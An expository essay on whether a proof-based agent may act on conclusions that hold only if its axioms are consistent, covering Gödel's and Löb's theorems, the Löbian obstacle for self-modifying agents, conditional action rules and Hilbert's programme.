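# Conditional trust in proofs: may an agent act on a conclusion that holds only if its axioms are consistent?

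## Proofs, consistency and the limits of self-trust

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from certain axioms, but not that the axioms deserve belief. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that a reasonably strong set of axioms cannot prove itself consistent, meaning free of contradiction, unless it is inconsistent. This raises the problem of conditional trust in proofs, which is whether an agent, human or machine, may act on a conclusion that holds only if its axioms are consistent. Logicians have worked on parts of this question for decades. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, took it up in the 2010s, when they tried to describe a machine that builds its own successors and has good reason to rely on them. Philosophers study a version of the question when they ask what entitles people to rely on axioms they cannot prove.

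### An agent that acts on proofs

An agent that follows the plain rule has a goal, a list of possible actions and a fixed set of axioms. For each action, it searches for a proof from the axioms of the sentence "this action achieves the goal", and it takes the first action for which it finds one. If it finds none, it does something harmless.

The best-known design of this kind is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a program that rewrites any part of its own code once an internal search finds a proof that the rewrite is worth making. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) classes it as a "proof-carrying gate". *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes smaller, working systems that can change themselves only through a gate, a small trusted checker that requires a proof with every change. The proposed change may come from a person, a language model or a blind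 search, none of which has to be trusted. Amin's main example is a stack of interpreters (programs that run other programs), where the proof must show that a change extends the system without altering what already worked. One accepted change lets a number at the head of a list act as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24. The gate rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result.

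How well such an agent does depends on its axioms, and it takes some vocabulary to describe how.

### Theories, proofs and sentences about proofs

Here, a theory T is a fixed list of axioms and inference rules that a machine can check and that is at least as strong as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA has a few axioms for "the next number after", addition and multiplication. It also has induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and the number after x has it whenever x does, then every number has it. Induction is an infinite family of axioms, one for each property the language can express. Checking whether a given sentence belongs to the family is still a routine mechanical task, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*.

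A proof in T is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Write x′ for the number after x. The axiom x + y′ = (x + y)′ gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′, and the axiom x + 0 = x gives 0′ + 0 = 0′. Together they give 0′ + 0′ = 0″, which is 1 + 1 = 2. Very large proofs are also finite lists of this kind. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof fills 175,187 modules. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, traced its main theorems to three standard axioms, on top of the rules built into Lean.

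T is consistent if there is no sentence A such that T proves both A and not-A. PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1 is inconsistent, since PA proves that 0 differs from 1. T is sound if everything it proves about the whole numbers is true. Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency, because a theory can prove something false without contradicting itself.

An inconsistent theory proves every sentence. Suppose T proves both A and not-A, and let B be any sentence. From A, T derives "A or B", and from "A or B" and not-A, it derives B. T therefore proves both "pressing the red button achieves the goal" and "leaving the red button alone achieves the goal", so an agent under the plain rule does whichever its search reaches first.

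Gödel gave every sentence and every finite list of sentences a code number so that statements about proofs could be expressed in arithmetic. Checking a proof is mechanical, so "n is the code of a proof of A in T" becomes an ordinary statement about whole numbers, which T can prove or refute for each n. Prov(A) is the sentence "some number is the code of a proof of A in T". For example, Prov(1 + 1 = 2) is true because the short derivation above has a code number. Con(T), which expresses that T is consistent, is the sentence "no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T".

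Prov(A) is a Σ1 statement, a claim that some number passes a mechanical check. "The agent presses the button at some step" is also Σ1. Con(T) is a Π1 statement, a claim that every number passes a mechanical check. "No step is ever unsafe" is also Π1, as is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Checking numbers one by one will eventually find an example if a Σ1 statement is true, or a counterexample if a Π1 statement is false. But it can never confirm a true Π1 statement, so anyone who wants assurance that a machine will never do something needs a proof.

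### What a theory cannot prove about itself

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is short: if T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T).

The argument starts from the diagonal lemma, which takes any property of code numbers expressible in arithmetic and constructs a sentence D such that T proves "D if and only if the code of D has the property". The Stanford Encyclopedia entry warns that the lemma gives only this provable equivalence, so the common description of D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has the property suggests too much. Applied to unprovability, the lemma gives a sentence G for which T proves "G if and only if not Prov(G)". If T proved G, that proof would have a code number, so T would also prove Prov(G). By the equivalence, T would prove not-Prov(G) as well, and would be inconsistent. So a consistent T does not prove G. PA can formalize this reasoning, and so can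 T, which means T proves "if Con(T), then not Prov(G)" and therefore "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, so a consistent T does not prove Con(T).

The inability to prove Con(T) in T is a slight loss on its own. As the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out, an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including its own consistency, so a proof of Con(T) in T would be no evidence that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also leaves room for a convincing argument for Con(T) from outside T. Set theory proves the consistency of PA, for example, though anyone who doubts PA is unlikely to find set theory more reassuring. The more serious loss is that T also cannot prove any sentence that implies Con(T), and many sentences that an agent would like to prove about itself imply it.

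Rewording Con(T) does not help much either. J. Barkley Rosser devised a variant of Prov that counts a proof of A only if no proof of not-A has a smaller code number. T proves its own consistency when consistency is expressed using this variant. But the variant agrees with ordinary provability only if T is consistent, so the agent learns nothing about the proofs it uses.

Gödel's theorem also implies that if PA is consistent, then PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent but unsound. A contradiction in the enlarged theory would amount to a proof in PA that PA is consistent, which the theorem rules out. The new axiom is false, so an agent that reasoned in the enlarged theory would hold a false belief about numbers, but it would never meet a contradiction that revealed the mistake.

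Trust in a proof has the form "if Prov(A), then A". A reflection principle asserts this for all sentences A or for a restricted class. Con(T) is the instance for the sentence 0 = 1. T proves that 0 = 1 is false, so "if Prov(0 = 1), then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "not Prov(0 = 1)". In 1955 Martin Löb answered a question that Leon Henkin had raised three years earlier, and his result covers every other instance. Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if Prov(A), then A", then T proves A.

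The proof needs three facts about Prov. P1: if T proves A, then T proves Prov(A). P2: T proves that if Prov(A → B) and Prov(A), then Prov(B), where the arrow means "if … then". P3: T proves Prov(A) → Prov(Prov(A)), which is P1 carried out inside T. Now assume that T proves Prov(A) → A, and let the diagonal lemma supply a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then A". T then proves each of these lines:

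1. S ↔ (Prov(S) → A), by the diagonal lemma.
2. S → (Prov(S) → A), one half of line 1.
3. Prov(S → (Prov(S) → A)), from line 2 by P1.
4. Prov(S) → Prov(Prov(S) → A), from line 3 by P2.
5. Prov(S) → (Prov(Prov(S)) → Prov(A)), from line 4 by P2 again.
6. Prov(S) → Prov(Prov(S)), which is P3.
7. Prov(S) → Prov(A), from lines 5 and 6.
8. Prov(A) → A, the assumption.
9. Prov(S) → A, from lines 7 and 8.
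10. S, from line 9 and the other half of line 1.
11. Prov(S), from line 10 by P1.
12. A, from lines 9 and 11.

The textbook compares this with a mock proof that Santa Claus exists. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, there is a Santa Claus". If S is true, then what it states holds, so there is a Santa Claus. This reasoning establishes S itself, so S is true and Santa exists. This is Curry's paradox. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable", and the result is a theorem rather than a paradox because the step from provable to true now has to be assumed. Lines 1 to 7 hold for any A. The proof first relies on trust, the assumption that A is true if it is provable, at line 8, and it derives A four lines later.

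A consistent T proves "if Prov(A), then A" only for sentences A that it already proves, so the assurance adds nothing. This holds even when A is true. For example, PA does not prove the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a true statement about colourings of finite sets, and therefore does not prove "if PA proves this theorem, then the theorem is true" either. Gödel's theorem is the special case in which A is 0 = 1, since if T proves Con(T), it also proves 0 = 1.

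### The doubling game

A primer by the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire explains why Löb's theorem, published in 1955, should matter to people who study machines. He wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that worked on self-modifying agents. His brief answer, in MIRI's *New report*, is that the theorem shows in its basic form the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. An agent that builds a successor (another agent, or a later version of itself) is in that position. If the successor also acts on proofs, the parent has to reason about what follows from a statement being provable.

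Fallenstein (2012), in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, turned this into a game. The player starts with a score of one. In each round the opponent, Professor Quirrell from the Harry Potter stories, presents the source code of a program. The player can then take the winnings, which ends the game with the current score, self-destruct, which ends the game and loses everything, or double down, which doubles the score and starts another round. After doubling down, the player makes no more choices. The program from the previous round makes the next move, and if it also doubles down, the program it accepted makes the move after that.

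Quirrell will bring about self-destruction if possible, so the player should double down only on safe programs. A program is unsafe if it starts some finite chain of programs in which each doubles down on the next and the last self-destructs. Safety is therefore a Π1 statement, because a program is safe if every finite chain starting with it, together with a record of the computations along the chain, passes a check that the chain does not end in self-destruction. Fallenstein deliberately left out the comparison of better and worse successors, which a real self-improving agent would also have to make, to isolate the question of whether a rewrite is safe at all.

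Let the player be a program that reasons in T. It searches the theorems of T, doubles down if it finds "this program is safe", and otherwise takes the winnings. Quirrell offers it a successor of the same design, with the same T. By reading the code, the parent can prove quite a lot. The successor never self-destructs on its own move, since its code allows only the other two options. And it doubles down on a program q only if T proves "q is safe". So T proves, for every q:

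*if the successor doubles down on q, then Prov(q is safe).*

To call the successor safe, the parent needs something slightly different:

*if the successor doubles down on q, then q is safe.*

To get from "q is provably safe in T" to "q is safe", an agent reasoning in T needs "if Prov(q is safe), then q is safe" for every q, which is a reflection principle for T. Let q be a program that self-destructs at once. T can easily prove that q is unsafe. If T also proved "if Prov(q is safe), then q is safe", then by Löb's theorem T would prove that q is safe, and T would be inconsistent. The agent therefore cannot prove in general that a successor reasoning in the same T will be right, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. The agent can show that the successor acts only on proofs, but it cannot conclude from this that the successor acts well, even though the agent itself acts on the same kind of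 proof.

Fallenstein's own players use a sequence of theories. PA(0) is PA, and PA(n+1) adds to PA(n), for every sentence C, the axiom "if PA(n) proves C, then C". Each theory after the first thus has a reflection principle for the one before it, but not for itself. The agent AI(n) checks the first 3^^^3 theorems of PA(n), a finite number far too large to write out, and doubles down on p if "p is safe" is among them.

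Suppose AI(7) controls the round and Quirrell offers AI(6). PA(7) proves that AI(6) doubles down only on programs that PA(6) proves safe. PA(7) also has the axiom "if PA(6) proves that q is safe, then q is safe" for every q, so it proves that everything AI(6) accepts is safe. Since AI(6) never self-destructs on its own move, AI(6) is safe as well. The proof is short, so AI(7) finds it and doubles down. Now suppose Quirrell offers AI(7) a copy of AI(7). The same proof would need the axiom "if PA(7) proves that q is safe, then q is safe", which first appears in PA(8), so AI(7) takes the winnings. Even if Quirrell offers AI(6), then AI(5) and so on, the run stops after seven doublings, because AI(0) has no weaker theory to rely on. Starting with a higher-numbered AI only delays this end, and each successor reasons in a weaker theory than its predecessor.

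Because AI(7) searches only finitely many theorems, PA(7) could in principle verify it by going through the entire search case by case, but that proof would be far too long for AI(7) to expect to find within the same limit. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) rules out this kind of proof by dropping the limit. In that paper, a bot is good if it accepts a piece of chocolate and accepts only good successors, and the bot under study accepts exactly those successors that T proves good. If T proved this bot good, T would prove of any chocolate-refusing bot that it is good if provably good. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that the chocolate-refusing bot is good, which is false by definition.

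The parent might avoid general reasoning altogether by working out exactly what the successor will do in each situation. In the discussion below Fallenstein's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose talk had posed the problem, objected that a successor whose every action the parent can compute in advance is no smarter than the parent, and that the interesting case is a successor with more memory and faster processors. A program can also recognise exact copies of itself and accept those. This works in the game, and one commenter described a variant in which it works even though the first program lacks the time to compute what its successors will do. Yudkowsky objected that this makes an exception for "self", which would not cover a copy that the agent built out of transistors by ordinary actions in the world. Fallenstein's own remedy replaced the fixed n of the ladder with an unknown number.

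Payor's remedy changes what the parent has to prove. A bot now counts as good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good in this new sense. The bot can immediately prove that it meets this definition, since it accepts no successor without a proof. It therefore accepts copies of itself, as well as everything the old bot accepted. But to conclude that the whole chain of successors will take the chocolate, someone still has to infer "good" from "provably good" at every link. Payor draws that inference from outside the system, by assuming that T is sound. The remedy therefore still depends on an outside reasoner's trust in T, which may be good enough for a designer who already trusts it.

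The obstacle can cause losses even when every successor would in fact behave well. *A simple model of the loebstacle* describes a row of agents, each of which may quit for a payoff of 0, explode for −10, or continue for a small positive amount plus whatever the next agent's choice brings. All reason in PA, and each tries to prove claims of the form "this action pays at least so much", from the highest payoff down, until it succeeds. Suppose the next agent's search begins with the claim that exploding pays more than −10. The claim is false, so the next agent would act on it only if PA were inconsistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the next agent won't explode, and the present agent quits and forgoes the gain. If PA proves that every agent examines a suitable claim about continuing first, a Löbian argument leads them all to continue. Confidence in a successor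 is rather fragile if it depends on the order of a search, as the post also concludes.

### Acting on proofs anyway

People routinely pass from "there is a proof" to "it is true". On 21 November 2026, one day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the 17 million lines as correct and expressed "full confidence" in them. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the intended statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. This care was warranted, because AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that a short spike of them turned up in other checkers and in Lean's kernel, the small program that has to approve every proof. Breitner responded with a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness.

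All of this work helps determine whether the 17 million lines are a proof. It doesn't show whether the axioms and rules behind them are consistent, and if they are, those axioms and rules can't prove it. The mathematicians who now rely on the Riemann hypothesis take the step that PA(7) cannot justify for AI(7).

AI(7) also takes that step when it acts on its own proofs. It needs no theorem that PA(7) is reliable, because its code goes directly from proof to action. The lack of such a theorem is an obstacle only when AI(7) must approve another program that works the same way. One response is to write the missing assumption into the rule, and let the agent act when T proves "if T is consistent, the action achieves the goal". Another is to keep acting on proofs, as people do, without ever holding "T is sound" as an axiom or a theorem. Either way, the agent relies on something it has not proved,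 which leaves open what justifies doing so.

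## Acting on "if my axioms are consistent, this will work"

Write Works(a) for the sentence "action a achieves the goal". An agent under the plain rule takes action a when T proves Works(a). Under the conditional rule, it takes a when T proves

*Con(T) → Works(a).*

The agent keeps the same axioms, searches the same theorems and still does something harmless if the search fails. Con(T) appears only inside the sentence the agent looks for. It is not one of the agent's axioms, and the agent does not try to establish it before acting.

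The conditional rule permits some actions that the plain rule does not. Suppose a machine searches the proofs in T and explodes if it finds a contradiction. Switching it on is harmless if and only if T is consistent. A consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent under the plain rule leaves the machine off. Under the conditional rule, the agent needs only a proof of "if T is consistent, switching the machine on is harmless". T proves this in a few lines, so the agent switches the machine on.

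### What "my axioms" refers to

Instead of changing the rule, a designer could add Con(T) to T as a new axiom and let the agent follow the plain rule in the enlarged theory, T + Con(T). But the new axiom rules out only contradictions derived from the axioms of T, not contradictions whose derivation also uses Con(T).

This agent may take exactly the actions that the conditional rule allows in T, because by the deduction theorem, T + Con(T) proves a sentence A if and only if T proves Con(T) → A. If T proves Con(T) → A, then adding Con(T) as an axiom lets us derive A. For the other direction, we can take a proof of A in T + Con(T) and put "if Con(T), then" in front of every line. T can prove each new line. If the original line was an axiom of T, T also proves the longer version. If it was Con(T), the new line is the trivial Con(T) → Con(T). Where the old proof derived C from B and B → C, T can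 derive Con(T) → C from Con(T) → B and Con(T) → (B → C). The new proof ends with Con(T) → A and doesn't use Con(T) as an axiom.

So given unlimited time, the two agents find the same actions acceptable. They may still behave differently if each takes the first action for which it finds a proof, because they can find proofs in a different order.

A self-asserting theory S instead consists of T together with the axiom "S is consistent". The diagonal lemma allows such an axiom, even though it describes a list that includes itself. S proves its own consistency in one line, by citing the axiom. But S is at least as strong as PA, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent, however reliable T was. If T is PA, then S proves that 0 = 1, whereas PA + Con(PA) contains nothing false, assuming that PA is sound. In English, "my axioms are consistent" could describe either theory, depending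 on whether "my axioms" includes the assumption itself.

### The 2015 exchange

This ambiguity caused a misunderstanding soon after MIRI released LaVictoire's primer in March 2015. The primer's introduction also appeared on the forum LessWrong, as *An Introduction to Loeb's Theorem in MIRI Research*. It describes a machine called Deep Thought 1.0 (DT1), which takes an action only if it can show that the consequences are good on balance. DT1 is deciding whether to build Deep Thought 2.0 (DT2), which is better at deduction. It meets the Löbian obstacle when it tries to prove that DT2's deductions are reliable.

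A commenter called V_V asked why it should matter if DT1 can't prove that DT2's decisions, or even its own, are reliable. DT1 might still be able to prove that if its own decisions are reliable, DT2's are too, and V_V suggested that this was enough for all practical purposes. V_V thought this made sense even in the limiting case where DT2 is DT1 and the machine is asking why it should not destroy itself. On this view, Löb's theorem is little more than a formal way of showing that you can't prove you are not insane.

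LaVictoire replied by translating the suggestion into logic. The agent would rely on provability under the assumption that "its current formal system" is consistent, instead of provability in PA (or in PA + Con(PA), which would have the same difficulty). LaVictoire objected that this makes the system inconsistent, and that an agent which asks what it could show if its own deductions were reliable is open to "awful self-fulfilling prophecies". Another commenter thought LaVictoire had answered a different proposal. On this reading, which V_V confirmed, V_V wanted to change the criterion for acting, so that the agent does whatever it can prove to be good if it is consistent.

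The second commenter was right about the charge of inconsistency. An agent that searches T for a different kind of theorem doesn't alter T, so the search can't make T inconsistent. LaVictoire's objection is correct for the self-asserting theory, and "its current formal system" describes that theory if the system includes the assumption. LaVictoire was also right that moving to PA + Con(PA) doesn't remove the difficulty, since that theory can't prove its own consistency either.

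The warning about self-fulfilling prophecies is stronger than the rest of the thread suggests. V_V's first formulation assumed that DT1's *decisions* are reliable, and DT1 would make those decisions under the new rule. If the condition refers to the rule in this way, the rule allows every action, even if the agent's axioms never change. Nobody in the exchange spelled this out, but it follows from standard facts. Let the rule be "take a if T proves R → Works(a)", and let R be the sentence "every action that this rule allows achieves the goal". The diagonal lemma supplies such an R. By the deduction theorem, the rule allows a exactly when T + R proves Works(a). T + R has R as an axiom, so it proves, for every action a, "if T + R proves Works(a), then Works(a)". By Löb's theorem, T + R then proves Works(a) for every a. The rule therefore allows every action, including self-destruction, even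 if T is PA and all its theorems are true.

So it isn't enough to point out that only the decision rule changes. V_V's rule avoids this particular disaster because Con(T) is about T alone, not the agent's decisions.

However, the rule doesn't achieve the limiting case that V_V had in mind. In the doubling game, a copy of the agent would accept a program q if T + Con(T) proved that q is safe. To approve the copy, the agent would have to prove in T + Con(T) that every such q is safe. That is a reflection principle for T + Con(T), and T + Con(T) can't prove it unless it is inconsistent. The agent can approve a successor that follows the plain rule in T, since safety is one of the goals for which Con(T) is enough, but that successor can't approve a copy of itself. The second commenter conceded that the conditional rule "can't /increase/ in proof strength" from one agent to the next and hoped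 that it would at least help to avoid losing any, but in the doubling game it only delays the loss by one generation.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would have the same difficulty. A reply elsewhere in the discussion quotes a MIRI paper in which such a machine runs into the Löbian obstacle when it evaluates a very slightly modified version of its own proof searcher. If the modified machine also used the conditional rule, Con(T) would not be enough to justify the change.

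V_V then tried letting the condition refer to a version of the agent with unlimited computing resources. The other commenter answered that consistency depends only on the axioms and the rules of deduction, so extra resources don't affect it. V_V pointed out that a prover with limited resources might never reach a contradiction that its axioms imply. Both are correct, and V_V's point suggests the weaker condition that no *short* proof ends in a contradiction.

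An agent can prove that condition. *Proving Peano Arithmetic Partially Consistent?* uses Con(PA; t) for the statement that no proof in PA of at most t bits leads to a contradiction, and notes that PA proves this for any fixed t. There are only finitely many such proofs, and a computer could in principle check them all in time that grows exponentially with t. A limit of a million bits would cover every proof that most people will ever write or read. If a PA-based agent replaced Con(PA) with Con(PA; 1,000,000) in its rule, it would be back to the plain rule, because PA proves the new condition and therefore proves "if the condition holds, a works" exactly when it proves that a works. The agent might not notice this, because a proof that goes through all the cases would be far longer than a million bits.

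### A condition that nobody checks

Someone who says "if the ice is thick enough, I can walk across" would normally test the ice first. An agent under the conditional rule starts walking once it has proved that whole "if" statement, without testing the ice. The rule is therefore more permissive than the plain one, even though the "if" makes it look cautious.

Whenever T proves A, it also proves Con(T) → A, because a conditional is true whenever its second half is. So the conditional rule allows every action that the plain rule allows. If T is consistent, the conditional rule can also allow more, as in the exploding machine example. If T is inconsistent, it proves every statement, so both rules allow any action and the condition gives no protection.

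The agent can't check the condition by search, because Con(T) is a Π1 statement and no finite search can confirm it. Requiring a proof instead, so that the agent takes a only if T proves both Con(T) → Works(a) and Con(T), would be worse than having no check. A consistent T doesn't prove Con(T), so the agent would act only if its axioms were inconsistent. It could then do anything, because an inconsistent T proves both sentences for every a.

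The conditional rule can be unsafe even if T is consistent. The agent has proved in T that the action works if T is consistent, but a consistent theory can have false theorems, and this conditional may be one of them.

### A consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency

Let T be the consistent but unsound theory mentioned earlier, PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". What follows is a derivation from standard facts about provability. T proves each of these lines:

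1. Some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. This is the added axiom.
2. Every proof in PA is also a proof in T, because T has all of PA's axioms.
3. Some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T, from lines 1 and 2. In other words, not-Con(T).
4. Con(T) → Works(a), from line 3, because a conditional holds whenever its first half is false.

Line 4 holds for any action a whatsoever, so the conditional rule allows every action.

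Suppose two agents with this T play the doubling game, and Professor Quirrell offers them a program that self-destructs immediately. T proves that the program is unsafe, which takes only a short computation. Since T is consistent, it doesn't also prove that the program is safe, so the agent using the plain rule takes the winnings. The agent using the conditional rule needs a proof that if T is consistent, then the program is safe. Such a proof follows directly from the four lines above, so this agent doubles down and loses everything.

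Testing the condition would not have helped the agent. T is consistent, so the agent could search for a contradiction forever without finding one. For any fixed t, it could even prove in T that no proof of up to t bits derives a contradiction from its axioms, although T also proves that a contradiction can be derived from them.

As a partial safeguard, the agent could look for a proof of not-Con(T) and stop acting if it found one. Such a proof would mean that T is either inconsistent or, as here, consistent but proves that it isn't, and neither kind of theory is a good basis for the conditional rule. In this example the proof is so short that the agent would find it quickly. The safeguard is weaker for a less transparent theory, because a long search that fails to find a proof doesn't show that there is none.

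Nobody would deliberately give a machine the axiom "PA is inconsistent". For an agent that reasons in PA itself, the conditional rule is safe if PA is sound, because PA + Con(PA) is then sound as well. But the example is a problem for anyone who defends the rule by arguing that consistent axioms are enough to make it safe.

### How much more than consistency

By the deduction theorem, the conditional rule in T allows the same actions as the plain rule in T + Con(T). T + Con(T) is inconsistent exactly when T proves not-Con(T), and in that case the rule allows every action. So the rule is safe only if T + Con(T) is consistent. This is a stronger requirement than the condition written into the rule, which is only that T is consistent.

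Writing the stronger requirement into the rule doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent takes a if T proves "if T + Con(T) is consistent, a works". By the same reasoning, this rule is safe only if T remains consistent when "T + Con(T) is consistent" is added as an axiom, which is a still stronger requirement. The agent can keep strengthening the condition this way, but at each stage the rule is safe only under an assumption stronger than its condition.

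A designer can cover all these stages with the single assumption that every Σ1 sentence provable in T is true. In *Goedel's Second Revisited 2*, the logician Harvey Friedman calls this claim 1-Con(PA) when the theory is PA. The assumption implies that T is consistent, because 0 = 1 is a false Σ1 sentence. The sentence not-Con(T) is also Σ1, as it states that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. Since T is consistent, not-Con(T) is false, so T doesn't prove it, and T + Con(T) is consistent.

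If the assumption holds for T, it also holds for T + Con(T). Suppose T + Con(T) proves a Σ1 sentence B. Then T proves "not-Con(T) or B", which is also equivalent to a Σ1 sentence, so by the assumption it is true. Since not-Con(T) is false, B must be true. The same argument applies to T + Con(T) and to each theory reached by adding another consistency statement.

However, the agent needs a reason from outside T to believe 1-Con(T), because Friedman proves that T does not prove it. The proof considers the functions computed by programs that a theory can prove halt on every input. Adding 1-Con(T) to T as an axiom gives strictly more of these functions, so 1-Con(T) can't already be a theorem of T.

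The consistency of T + Con(T) is only a minimum requirement. An inconsistent theory would allow every action, but a consistent one can still prove false conclusions. Let T now be PA with the added axiom "PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent", which is false if PA is sound. T + Con(T) is nevertheless consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA + Con(PA) doesn't prove its own consistency, so adding the false axiom to it gives a consistent theory, U. U also proves that T is consistent. If T were inconsistent, PA would refute the added axiom. But the axiom is Σ1 and holds in U, so PA would also prove it and be inconsistent, contrary to Con(PA). U therefore proves everything that T + Con(T) proves, and since U is consistent, so is T + Con(T).

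Suppose an agent with this T can start a machine that searches PA + Con(PA) for a contradiction and pays a prize if it finds one. The agent wants to win the prize eventually. T proves that the machine will pay, so both the plain rule and the conditional rule allow the agent to start it and wait, but the machine never pays.

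## What consistency guarantees, and for how long

The agent with the prize machine wanted something to happen eventually, and it proved a false conclusion from consistent axioms. If it had wanted something never to happen, it could not have falsely proved from the same axioms that its goal would be met.

### "Never do harm"

Suppose T proves a Π1 statement A, such as "no step of this program is unsafe". If A were false, some step would be unsafe, say step 4,012. Anyone could confirm this by running the program to that step and checking it. T can reproduce any finite calculation as a proof, so T would prove "step 4,012 is unsafe", and therefore not-A. But T also proves A, so T would be inconsistent.

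A consistent T therefore proves no false Π1 statement, even if some of its axioms are false. An inconsistent T proves every statement, including the false Π1 ones. So T is consistent exactly when all its Π1 theorems are true.

An agent that follows the plain rule and only wants to avoid harm is therefore safe if T is consistent. Under the conditional rule, safety also requires T + Con(T) to be consistent. This is why the agent whose axioms included "PA is inconsistent" could commit to a program that self-destructs.

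Fallenstein's note *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, gives "do not destroy the world" as an example of a Π1 goal. For this to be Π1, a finite calculation must be able to settle, for each time t, whether the world survives until t. That holds if the world is computable and only a bounded amount of computation can happen before t. Even then, the guarantee covers only the agent's description of the world. If the description leaves out some way of doing harm, that harm could still occur even if the theorem about the description is true.

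### "Eventually succeed"

The argument fails for Σ1 statements. Suppose T proves "this program finishes at some step", but the program runs forever. T can also prove that it doesn't finish at step 1, that it doesn't finish at step 2, and so on. But a proof is finite and can't combine infinitely many of these results, so T may still be consistent.

For goals of this kind, T must be Σ1-sound, meaning that every Σ1 statement it proves is true. Friedman calls this property 1-Con. If a Σ1-sound theory proves that a program finishes, the program finishes.

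Σ1-soundness also covers some more complicated goals. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a Π2 statement, a claim that for every number there is another number such that the pair passes a mechanical check. If T proves it, then for each particular request T also proves the Σ1 statement that this request eventually gets an answer. If T is Σ1-sound, all of these Σ1 statements are true, so the Π2 statement is true too. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) states more generally that if all of a theory's Σn theorems are true, then so are all of its Πn+1 theorems.

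| Goal | Type of statement | What makes T's proofs of it reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Never do harm | Π1 | Consistency |
| Succeed within a million steps | Finite check | Consistency |
| Eventually succeed | Σ1 | Σ1-soundness |
| Eventually answer every request | Π2 | Σ1-soundness |

The second row suggests that an agent unsure whether its axioms are Σ1-sound can protect itself by insisting on a deadline. If T proved that an action succeeds within a million steps and this were false, a million-step calculation would refute it, and T would be inconsistent. In principle the agent loses little by this, because whenever an action eventually succeeds, T proves that it succeeds by some deadline. But the agent has to find that deadline, which may be too late to be useful.

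### Hilbert's programme

The Π1 argument is older than Gödel's theorems. It appears in a 1928 paper by the German mathematician David Hilbert, who wanted to justify using axioms about the infinite. L. E. J. Brouwer and Hermann Weyl had criticised mathematicians for reasoning about infinite totalities as if they were simply given. In 1921 Hilbert proposed to write out the disputed mathematics as a formal system and then prove, using only "finitary" methods, that the system never yields a contradiction. Finitary methods deal with concrete signs, such as rows of strokes, that a person can survey completely.

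Zach, in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, explains that Hilbert distinguished "real" statements, which a calculation can verify, from "ideal" ones. Hilbert compared real statements to consequences of physical laws that an experiment can check. Mathematicians could add ideal statements to make theories simpler and more complete, much as they had added imaginary numbers to the ordinary ones. Consistency was the "single but absolutely necessary" condition for adding them.

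Weyl asked why the consistency of a game played with formulas should make anyone believe the mathematics behind it. Hilbert's 1928 argument gives a partial answer. If a finitary proof rules out contradictions in the ideal system, then any checkable property that the system proves of every number does hold of every number, since a counterexample would lead to a contradiction. Likewise, an agent that uses its axioms only to prove that programs are safe doesn't need to believe what those axioms imply about infinite sets.

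Hilbert may not have seen this as the programme's main purpose. In *Hilbert's "Verunglueckter Beweis," the first epsilon theorem, and consistency proofs*, Zach points out that Hilbert and his collaborator Paul Bernays almost always described their aim as proving consistency, and never as showing that finitary methods can prove every real statement that ideal methods prove. Georg Kreisel later did the most to promote that interpretation.

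Saul Kripke argued in *The Collapse of the Hilbert Program* (2021) that Hilbert's approach implied more than consistency, namely what is now called 1-consistency, or Σ1-soundness. The reason lies in how Hilbert hoped to prove consistency. His formal systems had a term ε(A), which stands for an example of A if there is one, and an axiom stating that if A holds of any number t, it holds of ε(A). Take a proof with one such term in it:

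1. Replace ε(A) with 0 everywhere. Each use of the axiom becomes "if A holds of t, then A holds of 0", which a calculation can check.
2. If one of these statements is false, A must hold of the number t in it. Replace ε(A) with that number instead, and every use of the axiom becomes true.
3. The proof now starts from true statements about particular numbers, and its rules of inference lead only to further true statements. It therefore can't end in 0 = 1.

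If the original proof ended with "A holds of ε(A)", which means "there is an example of A", the procedure would also produce an example. So a version that worked for all of mathematics would have justified proofs that something eventually happens, as well as proofs that something never happens.

In 1928 Hilbert thought that the consistency of arithmetic had already been proved and that little remained to be done for analysis, the theory of the real numbers. His optimism rested on a consistency proof by Wilhelm Ackermann, in which John von Neumann found a flaw. Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem in September 1930, and he and von Neumann soon found the second independently. By the second theorem, PA cannot prove Con(PA) if PA is consistent. In that case, if PA can reproduce every finitary argument, there is no finitary proof of PA's consistency either. Gödel and Bernays at first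 hoped for finitary methods that PA could not reproduce. But since about 1934, according to Zach, almost everyone has accepted that PA can reproduce all the methods that counted as finitary before Gödel.

Gödel's theorem doesn't affect the Π1 argument itself, which PA can prove. It ruled out the finitary consistency proof that Hilbert needed to apply the argument. An agent that acts on a proof of "if T is consistent, this is safe" is in much the same position.

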